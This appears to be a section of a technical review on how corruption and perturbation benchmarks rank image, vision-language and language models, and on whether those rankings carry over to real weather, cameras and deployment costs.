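Fog affects a lidar more than a camera because the lidar's pulse crosses the fog twice. In the haze formula, the share of light that survives is therefore $e^{-2\beta d}$ for a lidar, compared with $e^{-\beta d}$ for a camera. With $\beta$ at 0.02 per metre and an object 25 metres away, 37% of the light survives for a lidar and 61% for a camera. At 100 metres, the shares are 2% and 14%.

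Corrupting a lidar scan may change which points it contains, whereas a corrupted photograph keeps the same pixels as the original. A missing beam deletes points, and snow adds points that belong to no labelled object, so testers who score every point need a rule for both cases. When testers score boxes around objects instead, missing beams can remove every point on a distant pedestrian, and no detector could find the pedestrian from that scan. Counting this as a miss is still reasonable for a self-driving car, because the pedestrian is still on the road, but the error reflects the sensor and not the model.

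The different-sensor test represents a change of equipment rather than damage. A model trained on one lidar receives scans from another, as might happen when a carmaker changes supplier.

### Models that match pictures with words

A CLIP model learns from pictures and captions to measure how well a picture fits a text. It classifies a picture by comparing it with a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a fire engine", and choosing the best match. The wording of these sentences affects the result. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) reports 57% accuracy for one CLIP model with a single sentence per class and 59% with 80 sentence templates. A suite for such models therefore has to use the same sentences and pictures for every model.

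Tu and colleagues compared 84 CLIP models with 127 other ImageNet classifiers on ten visual factors, such as pose, background and partial view. These factors are labels for variations that occur naturally in ImageNet photographs, so the pictures have no clean originals. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) nevertheless describes the factors as corruptions. Relative to their overall accuracy, CLIP models did better than the other classifiers on six of the ten factors and worse on pose and partial view.

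Tu and colleagues ran a narrower corruption test, in which they evaluated CLIP models trained on LAION on six of the 3D Common Corruptions, including fog, flash and focus errors. They plotted accuracy under corruption against clean accuracy and fitted separate lines for convolutional networks and transformers. The convolutional line was consistently steeper, especially at high severity, so they concluded that convolutional networks are more robust.

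A steeper line means only that accuracy under corruption rises faster with clean accuracy. Which type is more accurate under corruption depends on where the lines cross. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the models, first averaged over seven test sets with no added corruption, then over the six 3D corruptions at severity 5. DFN-2B is a collection of web images that another network filtered for quality.

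| Model | Training pictures | Seven ordinary test sets | 3D corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base (convolutional) | LAION-2B | 64 | 35 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | LAION-2B | 64 | 34 |
| ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B | 70 | 40 |
| ViT-L/14 (larger transformer) | LAION-2B | 72 | 42 |
| ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 78 | 50 |

When training pictures and accuracy on ordinary pictures are the same, the convolutional network leads by one point under corruption. Switching to the filtered pictures raises the transformers' accuracy under corruption by 6 to 8 points, though most of that gain is matched by a gain on ordinary pictures. For a buyer, the training data matters more here than the type of network.

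### Models that answer questions about pictures

Shin, Sampson and colleagues (2025), in *Losing the Plot*, tested how well general-purpose models read damaged charts. Each of their 100 multiple-choice questions asks which statement about a chart is false. They used ten of the 19 corruptions published by Hendrycks and Dietterich, at severities 2 and 4, after rejecting fog, frost, snow and frosted glass as implausible for documents. The table gives accuracy in percent, with all results for corrupted charts at severity 4.

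| Model | Clean | Mean of ten corruptions | Defocus blur | Motion blur | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88 | 70.3 | 50 | 77 | 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 | 62.9 | 51 | 45 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 70 | 56.8 | 54 | 49 | 61 |

The models keep their order on average, but the order reverses under defocus blur. With 100 questions, each accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the three results under defocus blur are too close to rank. Chance is less likely to explain why Gemini lost its 18-point lead over GPT-4o. The averages also need caution because the published table may contain a copying error. Claude and Gemini have identical accuracies and identical counts of comments about picture quality under contrast changes, Gaussian blur and impulse noise at severity 4.

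Unlike an ordinary classifier, these models can respond with a request for a better picture. Under defocus blur, GPT-4o's responses requested clarification or commented on the quality in 20 cases, compared with 9 for Claude and 11 for Gemini. If none of those cases counted as correct, GPT-4o answered 54 of its other 80 questions correctly (68%), while Claude and Gemini scored 56% each on theirs. Part of that advantage may come from not answering questions about the hardest charts. A suite should still report such responses separately, because requesting a clearer chart is often better than guessing.

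Shin and colleagues also masked up to 7% of each chart. Masking labels and other key areas lowered accuracy by 10 to 12 points, while masking a comparable area chosen without regard to content lowered it by 1 to 8 points. Some of the larger loss may come from questions that became impossible to answer once a label was hidden, rather than from weaknesses in the models.

According to Erol, tests with MMRobust-Bench, a suite of 14 corruptions and seven question sets, showed only a weak correlation between accuracy and robustness. Whether the chart results agree depends on how robustness is measured. The models rank in the same order by average accuracy under corruption as they do on clean charts. But their retention ratios are 0.80 for Gemini, 0.83 for Claude and 0.81 for GPT-4o, so the most accurate model keeps no larger share of its accuracy than the others.

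Erol compared two models small enough for phones or robots: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with its weights compressed to four bits each, and SmolVLM2-500M, which has about a fifteenth as many parameters. On 100 pictures that both had handled correctly, moderate blur lowered each model's accuracy by three points. If they failed on different pictures, the margin of error on the difference is nearly five points, so the equal losses are weak evidence that the models are equally robust.

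Changing the question separated the models much more clearly. When Erol asked whether an object visible in an everyday photograph was absent, SmolVLM2 wrongly answered yes every time and Qwen did so 14% of the time. A suite that corrupts only the images would not detect this weakness.

### Keeping the meaning of a text

A single typo can change a text's meaning, as when "The patient is now stable" becomes "The patient is not stable." CheckList, a 2020 method for testing language software, sorts tests by the answer the tester expects. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing one city with another in a hotel review. A directional test makes a change that should shift the answer in a known direction, such as adding a complaint to the review. Corruption suites for text consist of invariance tests, so each change has to preserve the correct answer.

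Recent suites check this directly. *perturber* (2026), a catalogue of 68 text changes in 11 families, measures how well each change preserves meaning, and the check exposed two defects in the suite's own programs. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) counts a change as safe if the correct answer stays the same and no necessary information disappears. GPT-5 judged 2,400 questions with the four riskiest changes (typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words) and found only five failures (0.2%), involving, for example, mathematical notation or the phrase "greater than". However, GPT-5 disagreed with human judges on 6% of the questions that both assessed, so the true failure rate could be well above 0.2%. This matters because many of the accuracy losses are only a few points.

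Severity is also harder to define for text. A tester can count typos, but one typo in "not" may matter far more than several in a greeting. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on French text with changes at low and high intensity. High-intensity keyboard typos lowered accuracy by 0.89 to 4.02 points, the largest losses in the study. Yet one model, Gemma-3-27B, lost less accuracy at high intensity than at low. All six models gave worse probabilities for their answers at high intensity, so accuracy alone did not measure all of the damage.

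### How language models rank

Romanou and colleagues tested two commercial models and six open-weight ones. The changes fall into four families: word changes (such as typos), padding (with spaces, quotation marks or blank lines), added context (such as a persona), and paraphrases. For each family, they took the percentage loss from the most damaging change and averaged it over six sets of multiple-choice questions. The last column averages the four families.

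| Model | Word changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
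| Llama 3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

Romanou and colleagues write that GPT-5 had the largest declines, but three open-weight models have larger average losses. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its result may understate what it can do. Padding affects the ranking most, because losses from it vary by 21 points across models, while losses from word changes vary by only 3. The first column is more relevant to a service whose users make typos but whose software never adds stray quotation marks, and the models are much closer there.

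As with photographs, combined changes did more damage than single ones, and their order mattered. Some pairs of changes lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, by up to about 45%. Step-by-step reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate, but its average accuracy loss from word changes fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

A single change altered the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. That figure counts any swap, even between adjacent models, so Spearman's rank correlation better shows how much the order changed. One swap of adjacent models gives a correlation of 0.94. Without worked examples in the prompt, splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation gave average correlations of 0.87 to 0.91, so few models moved far. Padding with quotation marks or blank lines gave 0.63 to 0.67.

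The effect on rankings also depends on the task. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) replaced words and rearranged sentences, and found that model ranks stayed stable on MMLU but shifted on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. Rearranging sentences moved GPT-OSS-120b from 14th to 9th on SQuAD.

Model size does not reliably predict robustness either. Larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU in that study, but larger models in the same family lost less on the French text. *LANTERN* (2026) tested several small and medium-sized models on noisy questions and found no clear correlation between size and robustness.

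### Is robustness separate from performance?

Romanou and colleagues consider robustness a separate property that average performance cannot reveal. Part of their case rests on a brittleness score. Let $Y$ be 1 if a model answers a question correctly and 0 if not, $D$ the question and $P$ the version of its text. The variance of $Y$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y\mid D]\big)+\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y\mid D)\big].$$

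The first part comes from some questions being harder than others, and the second from the model getting some versions of a question right and others wrong. The brittleness score is the second part divided by the total. It was about half for most open-weight models and over a quarter for the commercial ones.

These shares don't mean that half the answers are unstable. Two invented models with 100 questions each show why.

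| Model | Always right | Always wrong | Right on half the versions | Accuracy | Brittleness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 60 | 20 | 20 | 70% | 24% |
| G | 90 | 0 | 10 | 95% | 53% |

G has half as many unstable answers as F but more than twice the brittleness score, because all of its errors depend on the wording. An accurate and stable model can therefore have a high brittleness score.

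Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue nearly the opposite, that robustness arises once a model masters a task and may deserve less separate study. They gave nine open-weight models 100 questions from each of six datasets, in 24 versions that varied the wording, the number of worked examples, random added characters and the temperature, which sets how much chance affects the output. They counted a model as robust on a question if all 24 answers agreed. Across the 54 combinations of model and dataset, performance explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness.

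The models' answers agreed across versions more often than high accuracy alone would explain. A model that was right 97% of the time, independently in each version, would be right in all 24 only 48% of the time. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, the models were 95% to 97% accurate, and their answers agreed across all versions for 81% to 94% of reviews.

But the datasets range from easy film reviews to graduate-level science, with average accuracies from 97% down to 45%. About 87% of the variance in the published accuracies is between datasets, and only 13% is between models on the same dataset. The 92.4% therefore mostly shows that models are steadier on easy tasks than on hard ones, and is much weaker evidence of which of two models is steadier on one task. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differ by about one point in accuracy, but their robustness is 78%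 and 56%.

Agreement between answers also does not show whether they are right. In an older set of results that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reanalysed, with a different measure of consistency, Llama 3.1 8B scored only 4% on questions about financial tables. It still had the highest robustness of 14 models, at 0.63, because consistently wrong answers count as robust.

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, found no uniform ranking of two model families, but they measured something else.

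| | Ashury-Tahan and colleagues | Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Nine open-weight models | Four GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models |
| Material | Questions from six datasets | Wikipedia text |
| Changes | Mostly mild, meant to preserve the answer | Typos, synonyms, random substitutions and shuffled text, at up to 50% |
| Measure | Agreement between answers | Likelihood of the text, changes in generated text and internal activity |

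Chan and colleagues measured, among other things, negative log-likelihood, which rises as a model assigns lower probability to the text. When they replaced 30% of the text units with random ones, it rose by 0.86 less for the GPT-2 family than for Qwen2.5, but when they shuffled 30% of the text, it rose by 0.30 more for GPT-2. Which family is more robust therefore depends on the type of damage. However, the families divide text into units differently, which makes their likelihoods hard to compare, and GPT-2 dates from 2019. Chan and colleagues didn't measure task accuracy, so their result doesn't contradict the link between performance and consistency.

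*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) ran a test closer to a buyer's choice, comparing 41 models on one task, recognising what a user wants from a short request. Qwen2-7B had the highest clean accuracy, 71.8%, but lost 11.7 points when the requests contained typos, while Qwen2.5-7B lost only 1.3. The test used 500 requests and one random set of typos, so the exact losses are uncertain, but a 10-point gap is large enough to matter. Task performance is good evidence of which jobs a model does consistently, but a buyer choosing between models for one job still needs to test them on altered text.

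## Whether a ranking holds outside the suite

A ranking on synthetic corruptions helps a buyer only if the top model also does best on pictures that differ because of real weather, cameras or places. Researchers check this by running the same models on synthetically corrupted pictures and on unedited ones. Their results disagree, largely because the unedited pictures differ from ordinary test pictures in ways that vary widely between studies.

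### New photographs with no added damage

Taori and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions, using about a billion predictions. The models include 78 with standard ImageNet training, 86 that use a technique meant to improve robustness, and 30 trained on much more data. The synthetic conditions include 38 corruptions, images repainted in other styles, and adversarial attacks.

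The study also included seven tests of natural shifts, which arise without any image editing. Four use pictures that other researchers collected separately from ImageNet's test set. These include ImageNetV2, which repeated ImageNet's collection procedure, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes. Two tests check whether a model's answers hold across nearly identical video frames. The last, ImageNet-A, contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong.

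For each natural test, Taori and colleagues plotted every model's accuracy on that test against its clean accuracy, then fitted a line to the ordinary models. The line explains almost all the variation between ordinary models on ImageNetV2 ($r^2$ rounds to 1.00) and 95% of it on ObjectNet. Most models with robustness techniques also lie close to the line, so the techniques added little beyond what clean accuracy predicts.

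A second plot compares effective robustness, the accuracy beyond that prediction, on corruptions and on ImageNetV2. Among models with special training or extra data, the correlation was 0.24, so one measure explains about 6% of the variation in the other. For deliberate attacks, the correlation was −0.05.

Extra training data was the main exception, but its benefit was small and uneven. Among the more accurate models, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes had the highest effective robustness on ImageNetV2, at 2.1 percentage points. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images scored −0.23. Taori and colleagues also trained models on as little as one thirty-second of ImageNet, which lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. The variety or quality of the data may therefore matter more than the amount.

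These results are strong evidence against treating an ImageNet-C score as a measure of general robustness, but they are much weaker evidence on whether a fog score predicts accuracy in fog. ImageNetV2 is a new sample of ordinary photographs, which people label about as accurately as the original test set, so a network that handles noise well gains little from that ability there. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 also varied by only a point or two among the better models, which left little variation for any corruption score to predict.

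Taori and colleagues accept that particular corruptions may predict more than the average over all corruptions does. Results on brightness and Gaussian blur tracked results on the newly collected test sets better than those on most other corruptions. However, training models on those two corruptions did not give them substantial effective robustness on the same test sets, so the link is probably not causal.

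### Real blur, drawings and shopfronts

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, tested ImageNet-C's blurs against real ones. They searched Flickr for the names of ImageNet classes plus the word "blurry", and collected 1,000 photographs from 100 classes. They found that augmentation methods that help with synthetic blur also improved accuracy on these photographs, and concluded that synthetic blur is a fair stand-in for real blur. The collection is small, and its photographs have no sharp originals, so a tester can't tell how much of a model's error comes from the blur. The photographs are still useful for comparing models because every model is tested on the same ones.

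Some gains carried over to pictures with no camera damage. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 images of paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. The table gives error rates in percent for a ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs of those classes and on the renditions.

| Training | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 63.9 |
| Pre-training on ImageNet-21K | 7.0 | 62.8 |
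| Speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 |
| Art-style pictures | 8.9 | 58.5 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 |

DeepAugment with AugMix lowers the error on renditions by 10.7 points without improving accuracy on photographs, so better clean accuracy can't explain the gain. This combination also does very well on ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the gain to weaker reliance on texture. Ordinary classifiers rely heavily on natural textures, which line drawings lack, and varied augmentation reduces that reliance.

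The same kind of training did not help when the country changed. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to recognise 20 types of business from Google StreetView pictures of shopfronts in the United States, Mexico and Canada. They then tested the networks on pictures from a different year, camera or country, changing one at a time. On French shopfronts, the error rate roughly doubled whichever augmentation they used. French shopfronts differ in architecture and design, and training with added noise or distorted textures does not expose a network to those differences.

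Hendrycks and colleagues present their results as a rebuttal of Taori and colleagues, but the two groups agree on much of the evidence. Taori and colleagues also found that DeepAugment with AugMix had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet-R, at 11.2 points. The two groups disagree mostly about how far to generalise from particular datasets. Corruption training helps with some natural shifts, especially those that alter texture or fine detail, and does little for others.

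### Choosing corruptions that predict natural shifts

A different list of corruptions might predict natural shifts better than ImageNet-C does. Laugros and colleagues compared ImageNet-C with their largest balanced suites, which take three corruptions from each of their six categories. The table gives the correlations, across 21 models, between the accuracy drop on each suite and the drop on each natural collection.

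| Natural collection | Balanced suites | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Sketches | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| ObjectNet | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The balanced suites did better on three collections and worse on ImageNetV2, a result that Laugros and colleagues could not explain. The evidence for an overall improvement is tentative. With only 21 models, a correlation of 0.70 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.9. Laugros and colleagues also used the same models and collections to develop their design rules and make the final comparison, which gave the balanced suites an advantage.

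An invented example shows how ImageNet-C's correlation of 0.86 with ImageNetV2 and the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found can both be true, although they seem to conflict. The entries are accuracies in percent, and L is model J with extra training on noise.

| Model | Clean | Corrupted | Natural shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 60 | 25 | 48 |
| J | 70 | 40 | 60 |
| K | 80 | 55 | 72 |
| L | 70 | 58 | 60 |

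From H to J to K, the loss from corruption shrinks from 35 points to 30 to 25, and the loss from the natural shift shrinks from 12 to 10 to 8. The two losses are perfectly correlated across these three models because better models lose less on both tests. L scores 18 points higher than J on corrupted pictures but no higher on the natural shift. Taori and colleagues' measure shows this lack of progress because it removes the effect of clean accuracy, which a correlation between plain drops includes. Laugros and colleagues say their models had comparable clean accuracy, but the models range from a small ResNet-18 to a very large ResNeXt-101, so general quality probably explains part of the correlations they found.

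In this example, a buyer who relied on the suite would choose L, which it ranks first, although K is 12 points more accurate on the natural shift. This can happen even when the correlation over many models is high, because the top places on a leaderboard tend to go to models with special training.

### Real weather and real noise

The most direct way to test synthetic corruptions is to compare them with real ones. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) does this for semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. The paper tests models trained on Cityscapes, a standard collection of street scenes, on Cityscapes pictures with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3, and on ACDC, a collection of similar scenes photographed at night and in real fog, rain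 and snow. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes.

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation between models' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

ImageNet-C's brightness corruption only lightens pictures and its fog ignores distance, which may explain the two weak results. But how realistic a corruption looks is an unreliable guide to how well it predicts performance under real conditions. Synthetic snow looks quite different from real snow yet predicts performance in it well, and synthetic frost predicts performance in real fog better than synthetic fog does.

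Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the average that testers don't need to photograph such conditions, but their own results for fog and night contradict this. The scores are also not adjusted for clean performance, so part of the 0.76 reflects the general quality of the models. That applies to every row of the table, so it can't easily explain why snow does so much better than fog.

Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2026), in *RobustSpring*, also claim that results on their suite indicate real-world robustness. The suite covers optical flow, which estimates how far each point in a picture moves between two video frames; stereo, which estimates distance from a pair of cameras; and scene flow, which estimates motion in three dimensions. The suite applies 20 corruptions, each at one severity, to 2,000 frames of computer-generated film. Where it makes sense, a corruption stays consistent over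 time, between the two cameras and with the depth of the scene. A snowflake, for example, follows a path through space and appears in the correct place in both views.

The suite compares a model's output on a corrupted picture with its own output on the clean one. For optical flow the score is

$$R^c=\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i\in\Omega}\big\|f_i(I)-f_i(I^c)\big\|,$$

where $I$ is the clean picture, $I^c$ the corrupted one, $\Omega$ the set of pixels and $f_i$ the estimated motion at pixel $i$. The result is the average change in the estimate, in pixels. Like the flip rate, this score ignores whether the answer is right, so Oei and colleagues report accuracy separately.

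One study tested 17 models, nine of them for optical flow. FlowNet2 came eighth of those nine by average score, mainly because rain changed its estimates by 64 pixels on average. It came third by median score over the 20 corruptions. Over the four noise corruptions, its estimates changed by about 1.5 pixels on average, the smallest change of any model. An overall ranking would therefore mislead someone choosing a model only to handle sensor noise.

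To check the suite against real noise, Oei and colleagues took the noisiest 10% of frames from KITTI, a collection of real driving scenes, and measured how much less accurate each optical-flow model was on them than on the other frames. Models that were relatively robust to noise in the suite were mostly so on KITTI too. FlowFormer did better on KITTI than its suite results suggested, possibly because it had memorised KITTI scenes in training. The result is encouraging for noise, but Oei and colleagues did not check the suite's rain, snow or blur against real examples, or test scene flow and stereo models on real noise. The noisy frames also show different scenes from the others, so they may be harder for other reasons.

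### Searching for people from drones

AegisBench, a drone-search preprint by Vinaykumar and Kamasani, uses nine corruptions that imitate flood, wildfire, storm and earthquake. It tests three detectors with different designs (Faster R-CNN, RT-DETR and YOLOv11) under 27 corrupted conditions and one clean one on each of two image collections, HERIDAL and SARD, which gives 168 results. HERIDAL has 101 large test pictures of wilderness with 337 people in them. SARD has 862 smaller test pictures of staged rescue scenes, taken from lower altitude, with 1,097 people.

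The table gives recall, the percentage of people found, at the highest severity and with each detector's threshold frozen on clean pictures.

| Corruption | HERIDAL: Faster R-CNN | HERIDAL: RT-DETR | HERIDAL: YOLOv11 | SARD: Faster R-CNN | SARD: RT-DETR | SARD: YOLOv11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5 | 79.2 | 76.9 | 87.9 | 88.8 | 89.1 |
| Glare on water | 61.4 | 68.2 | 65.3 | 62.9 | 64.6 | 66.6 |
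| Muddy water | 2.4 | 4.2 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 7.4 | 19.1 |
| Standing water | 32.6 | 47.2 | 39.8 | 48.9 | 45.9 | 49.5 |
| Smoke | 14.8 | 32.0 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 31.9 | 39.1 |
| Firelight | 40.1 | 8.6 | 14.5 | 40.7 | 11.8 | 9.9 |
| Dust | 9.8 | 7.1 | 10.4 | 16.0 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Low light | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Rain | 0.3 | 0.3 | 5.6 | 77.8 | 84.0 | 85.5 |
| Motion blur | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 39.8 | 32.9 | 47.8 |

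Some differences between the detectors hold on both HERIDAL and SARD. Faster R-CNN detects about 40% of people in firelight on both, far more than the other detectors, and YOLOv11 leads in smoke on both. The overall ranking is less consistent. Averaged over the nine corruptions, RT-DETR and Faster R-CNN have nearly equal recall on HERIDAL (19% and 18%), but on SARD RT-DETR's recall is about six points lower than Faster R-CNN's.

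Rain and motion blur change rank even more between datasets. Rain is the mildest corruption on SARD and one of the most damaging on HERIDAL. Vinaykumar and Kamasani attribute this to their scaling by frame width rather than to HERIDAL's higher altitude. The scaling makes the blur several times longer, relative to the people, in HERIDAL's large pictures than in SARD's. They have not yet tested this explanation by scaling the blur to the size of the people instead.

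The failure in low light does not depend on the threshold or on a single training run. Mean average precision, which covers all thresholds, was at most 0.01 for every detector at the highest severity. Two more copies of YOLOv11, trained with different seeds, also found nobody on SARD. At the mildest level of low light on HERIDAL, Faster R-CNN still found 45% of people, while YOLOv11 found 5% and RT-DETR none. Faster R-CNN has the lowest recall of the three on clean images, so a buyer who relied on clean results would have chosen a worse detector for dusk.

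To compare synthetic darkness with real darkness, Vinaykumar and Kamasani took the 300 darkest pictures from a test set of VisDrone, a collection of drone photographs, and confirmed by eye that each showed dusk or night. The YOLOv11 trained on SARD found 2 of the 759 people in them, which is similar to the synthetic result. Darkness may not be the only reason, because VisDrone's night pictures show city streets under artificial light, and their pedestrians differ from SARD's actors in size and surroundings. Vinaykumar and Kamasani acknowledge that they have no daytime control to show whether the detector would also do badly on the same streets at noon.

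They also tried to correct the problem by adding darkened pictures at the two milder levels to the SARD training set. At the highest level, which was not in the training set, recall rose from zero to 19% for YOLOv11, 12% for Faster R-CNN and 6% for RT-DETR, so even the darkest synthetic pictures contain some usable information. On the real night pictures, the retrained YOLOv11 found 4 people instead of 2, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

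Judged by synthetic low light alone, the retraining would have looked successful for all three models, but it also changed how they handled other corruptions. Over the 24 conditions with those corruptions, average recall rose by 3.7 points for Faster R-CNN but fell by 1.9 for YOLOv11 and 4.3 for RT-DETR.

The night test is a warning about synthetic gains, but it can't show whether AegisBench's ranking holds in real darkness. The test included only YOLOv11, so it produced no real-world ranking to compare with the synthetic one. It also can't show whether flaws in the simulated darkness caused the misses. If unfamiliar streets caused most of them, even a perfect simulation of darkness would have helped very little.

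### A small network for mango leaves

Specialist networks make general rankings harder to use. *From Code to Field* compares five networks that identify diseases from pictures of mango leaves, under 19 corruptions at five severities. The smallest, LCNN, was designed for this task, and the other four were first trained on ImageNet. Lower is better in every column, and the last two columns give errors under one corruption as a percentage of ResNet-101's.

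| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE | Defocus blur | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCNN | 0.5 | 48.9 | 134.7 | 34 | 116 |
| VGG-16 | 0.6 | 63.4 | 175.2 | 80 | 66 |
| Xception | 2.1 | 94.5 | 260.7 | 76 | 130 |
| ResNet-101 | 31.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 28.9 | 105.3 | 135.9 | 127 | 103 |

LCNN has the lowest mCE by a wide margin. The ranking also differs from ImageNet-C's, where ResNet-50 does clearly better than VGG-19, a close relative of VGG-16. A farm adviser who relied on a general leaderboard would have chosen one of the worst models here.

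The comparison with the ResNets is less impressive than it looks, because both ResNets misclassify about three in ten clean pictures. VGG-16 and Xception make very few errors on the same pictures, so the ResNets' training probably went badly. Their large clean error also explains how ResNet-101 can have the best relative mCE. VGG-16 is the fairer comparison, and LCNN beats it on 14 of the 19 corruptions but loses on brightness, contrast, colour saturation, fog and snow. Changes in light and colour are common in an orchard, so the better choice between the two depends on the conditions.

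The test may also overstate the networks' accuracy. The researchers corrupted all 4,000 pictures in the collection, 80% of which were training pictures. LCNN's clean error is 0.5% in the robustness test but about 3% on held-out pictures, which suggests that the test included pictures used to train it. It is reasonable to guess that LCNN would also lead on photographs from working farms, but the study included none.

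### When to expect a ranking to transfer

A ranking based on synthetic image damage is most likely to hold for real damage when both have the same physical cause, the models do the same task, and the objects are a similar size in the picture.

Matching the cause means altering the picture by the same process, not just using the same name. An out-of-focus lens spreads light much as a blur program does, which fits the good results for real blur. Night reduces the light and increases the relative noise, and a program that brightens pictures does neither. A change of country has no counterpart in a corruption suite. Snow shows that a crude imitation sometimes works, but a tester needs some real pictures to find out whether it does.

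The task matters because models use different details for different tasks. A network can recognise a car from its outline but need fine texture to tell one leaf disease from another, so blur that is harmless in the first task may greatly reduce accuracy in the second. The ranking of the models can also change between tasks, as the mango results suggest.

Size is the easiest of the three to check. For blur, a tester can divide the blur's length by the object's width. If a person is 64 pixels wide, AegisBench's strongest blur covers 1.6 body widths on HERIDAL and 0.25 on SARD, so the same severity level is not equally difficult on the two datasets. A test for a new drone should match this ratio to the people the drone will photograph. It should also match haze by optical depth and sensor noise by its strength after resizing.

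Even when a suite matches the expected conditions well, its ranking may not hold for models that score nearly the same or were trained specifically on the test's corruptions. A tester can check their order by running all the candidates on real pictures of the expected condition and on pictures of the same places in good conditions. Comparing the two sets separates the effect of fog or darkness from the effect of an unfamiliar place, which the VisDrone test could not do.

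## From a ranking to a deployment decision

A buyer can use a ranking to see which model did best on a list of conditions. Before installing that model, the buyer also needs to know how often each condition will occur, how serious each kind of mistake would be, and whether even the top model is good enough.

### How often each condition occurs

In the earlier invented example, model A's error rates are 0.20 on clean pictures, 0.54 in noise and 0.30 in fog; B's are 0.30, 0.63 and 0.31, and C's are 0.20, 0.43 and 0.40. If $p_k$ is the share of pictures taken in condition $k$, counting clean pictures as a condition, the expected error of model $f$ in use is

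$$E_{\text{use}}^f=\sum_k p_k\,E_k^f.$$

Suppose 90% of a coastal camera's pictures are clean, 2% are noisy and 8% are foggy. A's expected error is then 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.54 + 0.08 × 0.30 = 0.215. The table compares this camera with one that works mostly at night, where 40% of pictures are clean, 50% are noisy and 10% are foggy.

| Model | Coastal camera | Night camera |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.215 | 0.380 |
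| B | 0.307 | 0.466 |
| C | 0.221 | 0.335 |

A is slightly better for the coast and C is clearly better for the night. As before, A makes fewer errors than C whenever fog is more than 1.1 times as common as noise, and on the coast fog is four times as common. The buyer's estimate of that ratio would have to be 3.6 times too high for C to be the better choice, so a rough estimate is enough.

Weather records and logs from existing cameras are the obvious sources for these estimates. They usually record hours, but the formula uses shares of pictures. If the camera takes a picture only when a boat passes, and few boats sail in fog, fog will account for a smaller share of the pictures than of the year.

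### What each error costs

Mistakes in some conditions do more harm than in others. If an error in condition $k$ costs $c_k$, the expected cost per picture is

$$\text{cost}^f=\sum_k p_k\,c_k\,E_k^f.$$

Suppose an error in noise costs the coastal buyer 5 and any other error costs 1, because noisy pictures come at night, when nobody else is watching the water. A's expected cost is then 0.258 and C's is 0.255, so C moves ahead. The order changes when an error in noise costs more than 3.6 times as much as one in fog. This is the same factor as before because the formula multiplies frequency by cost.

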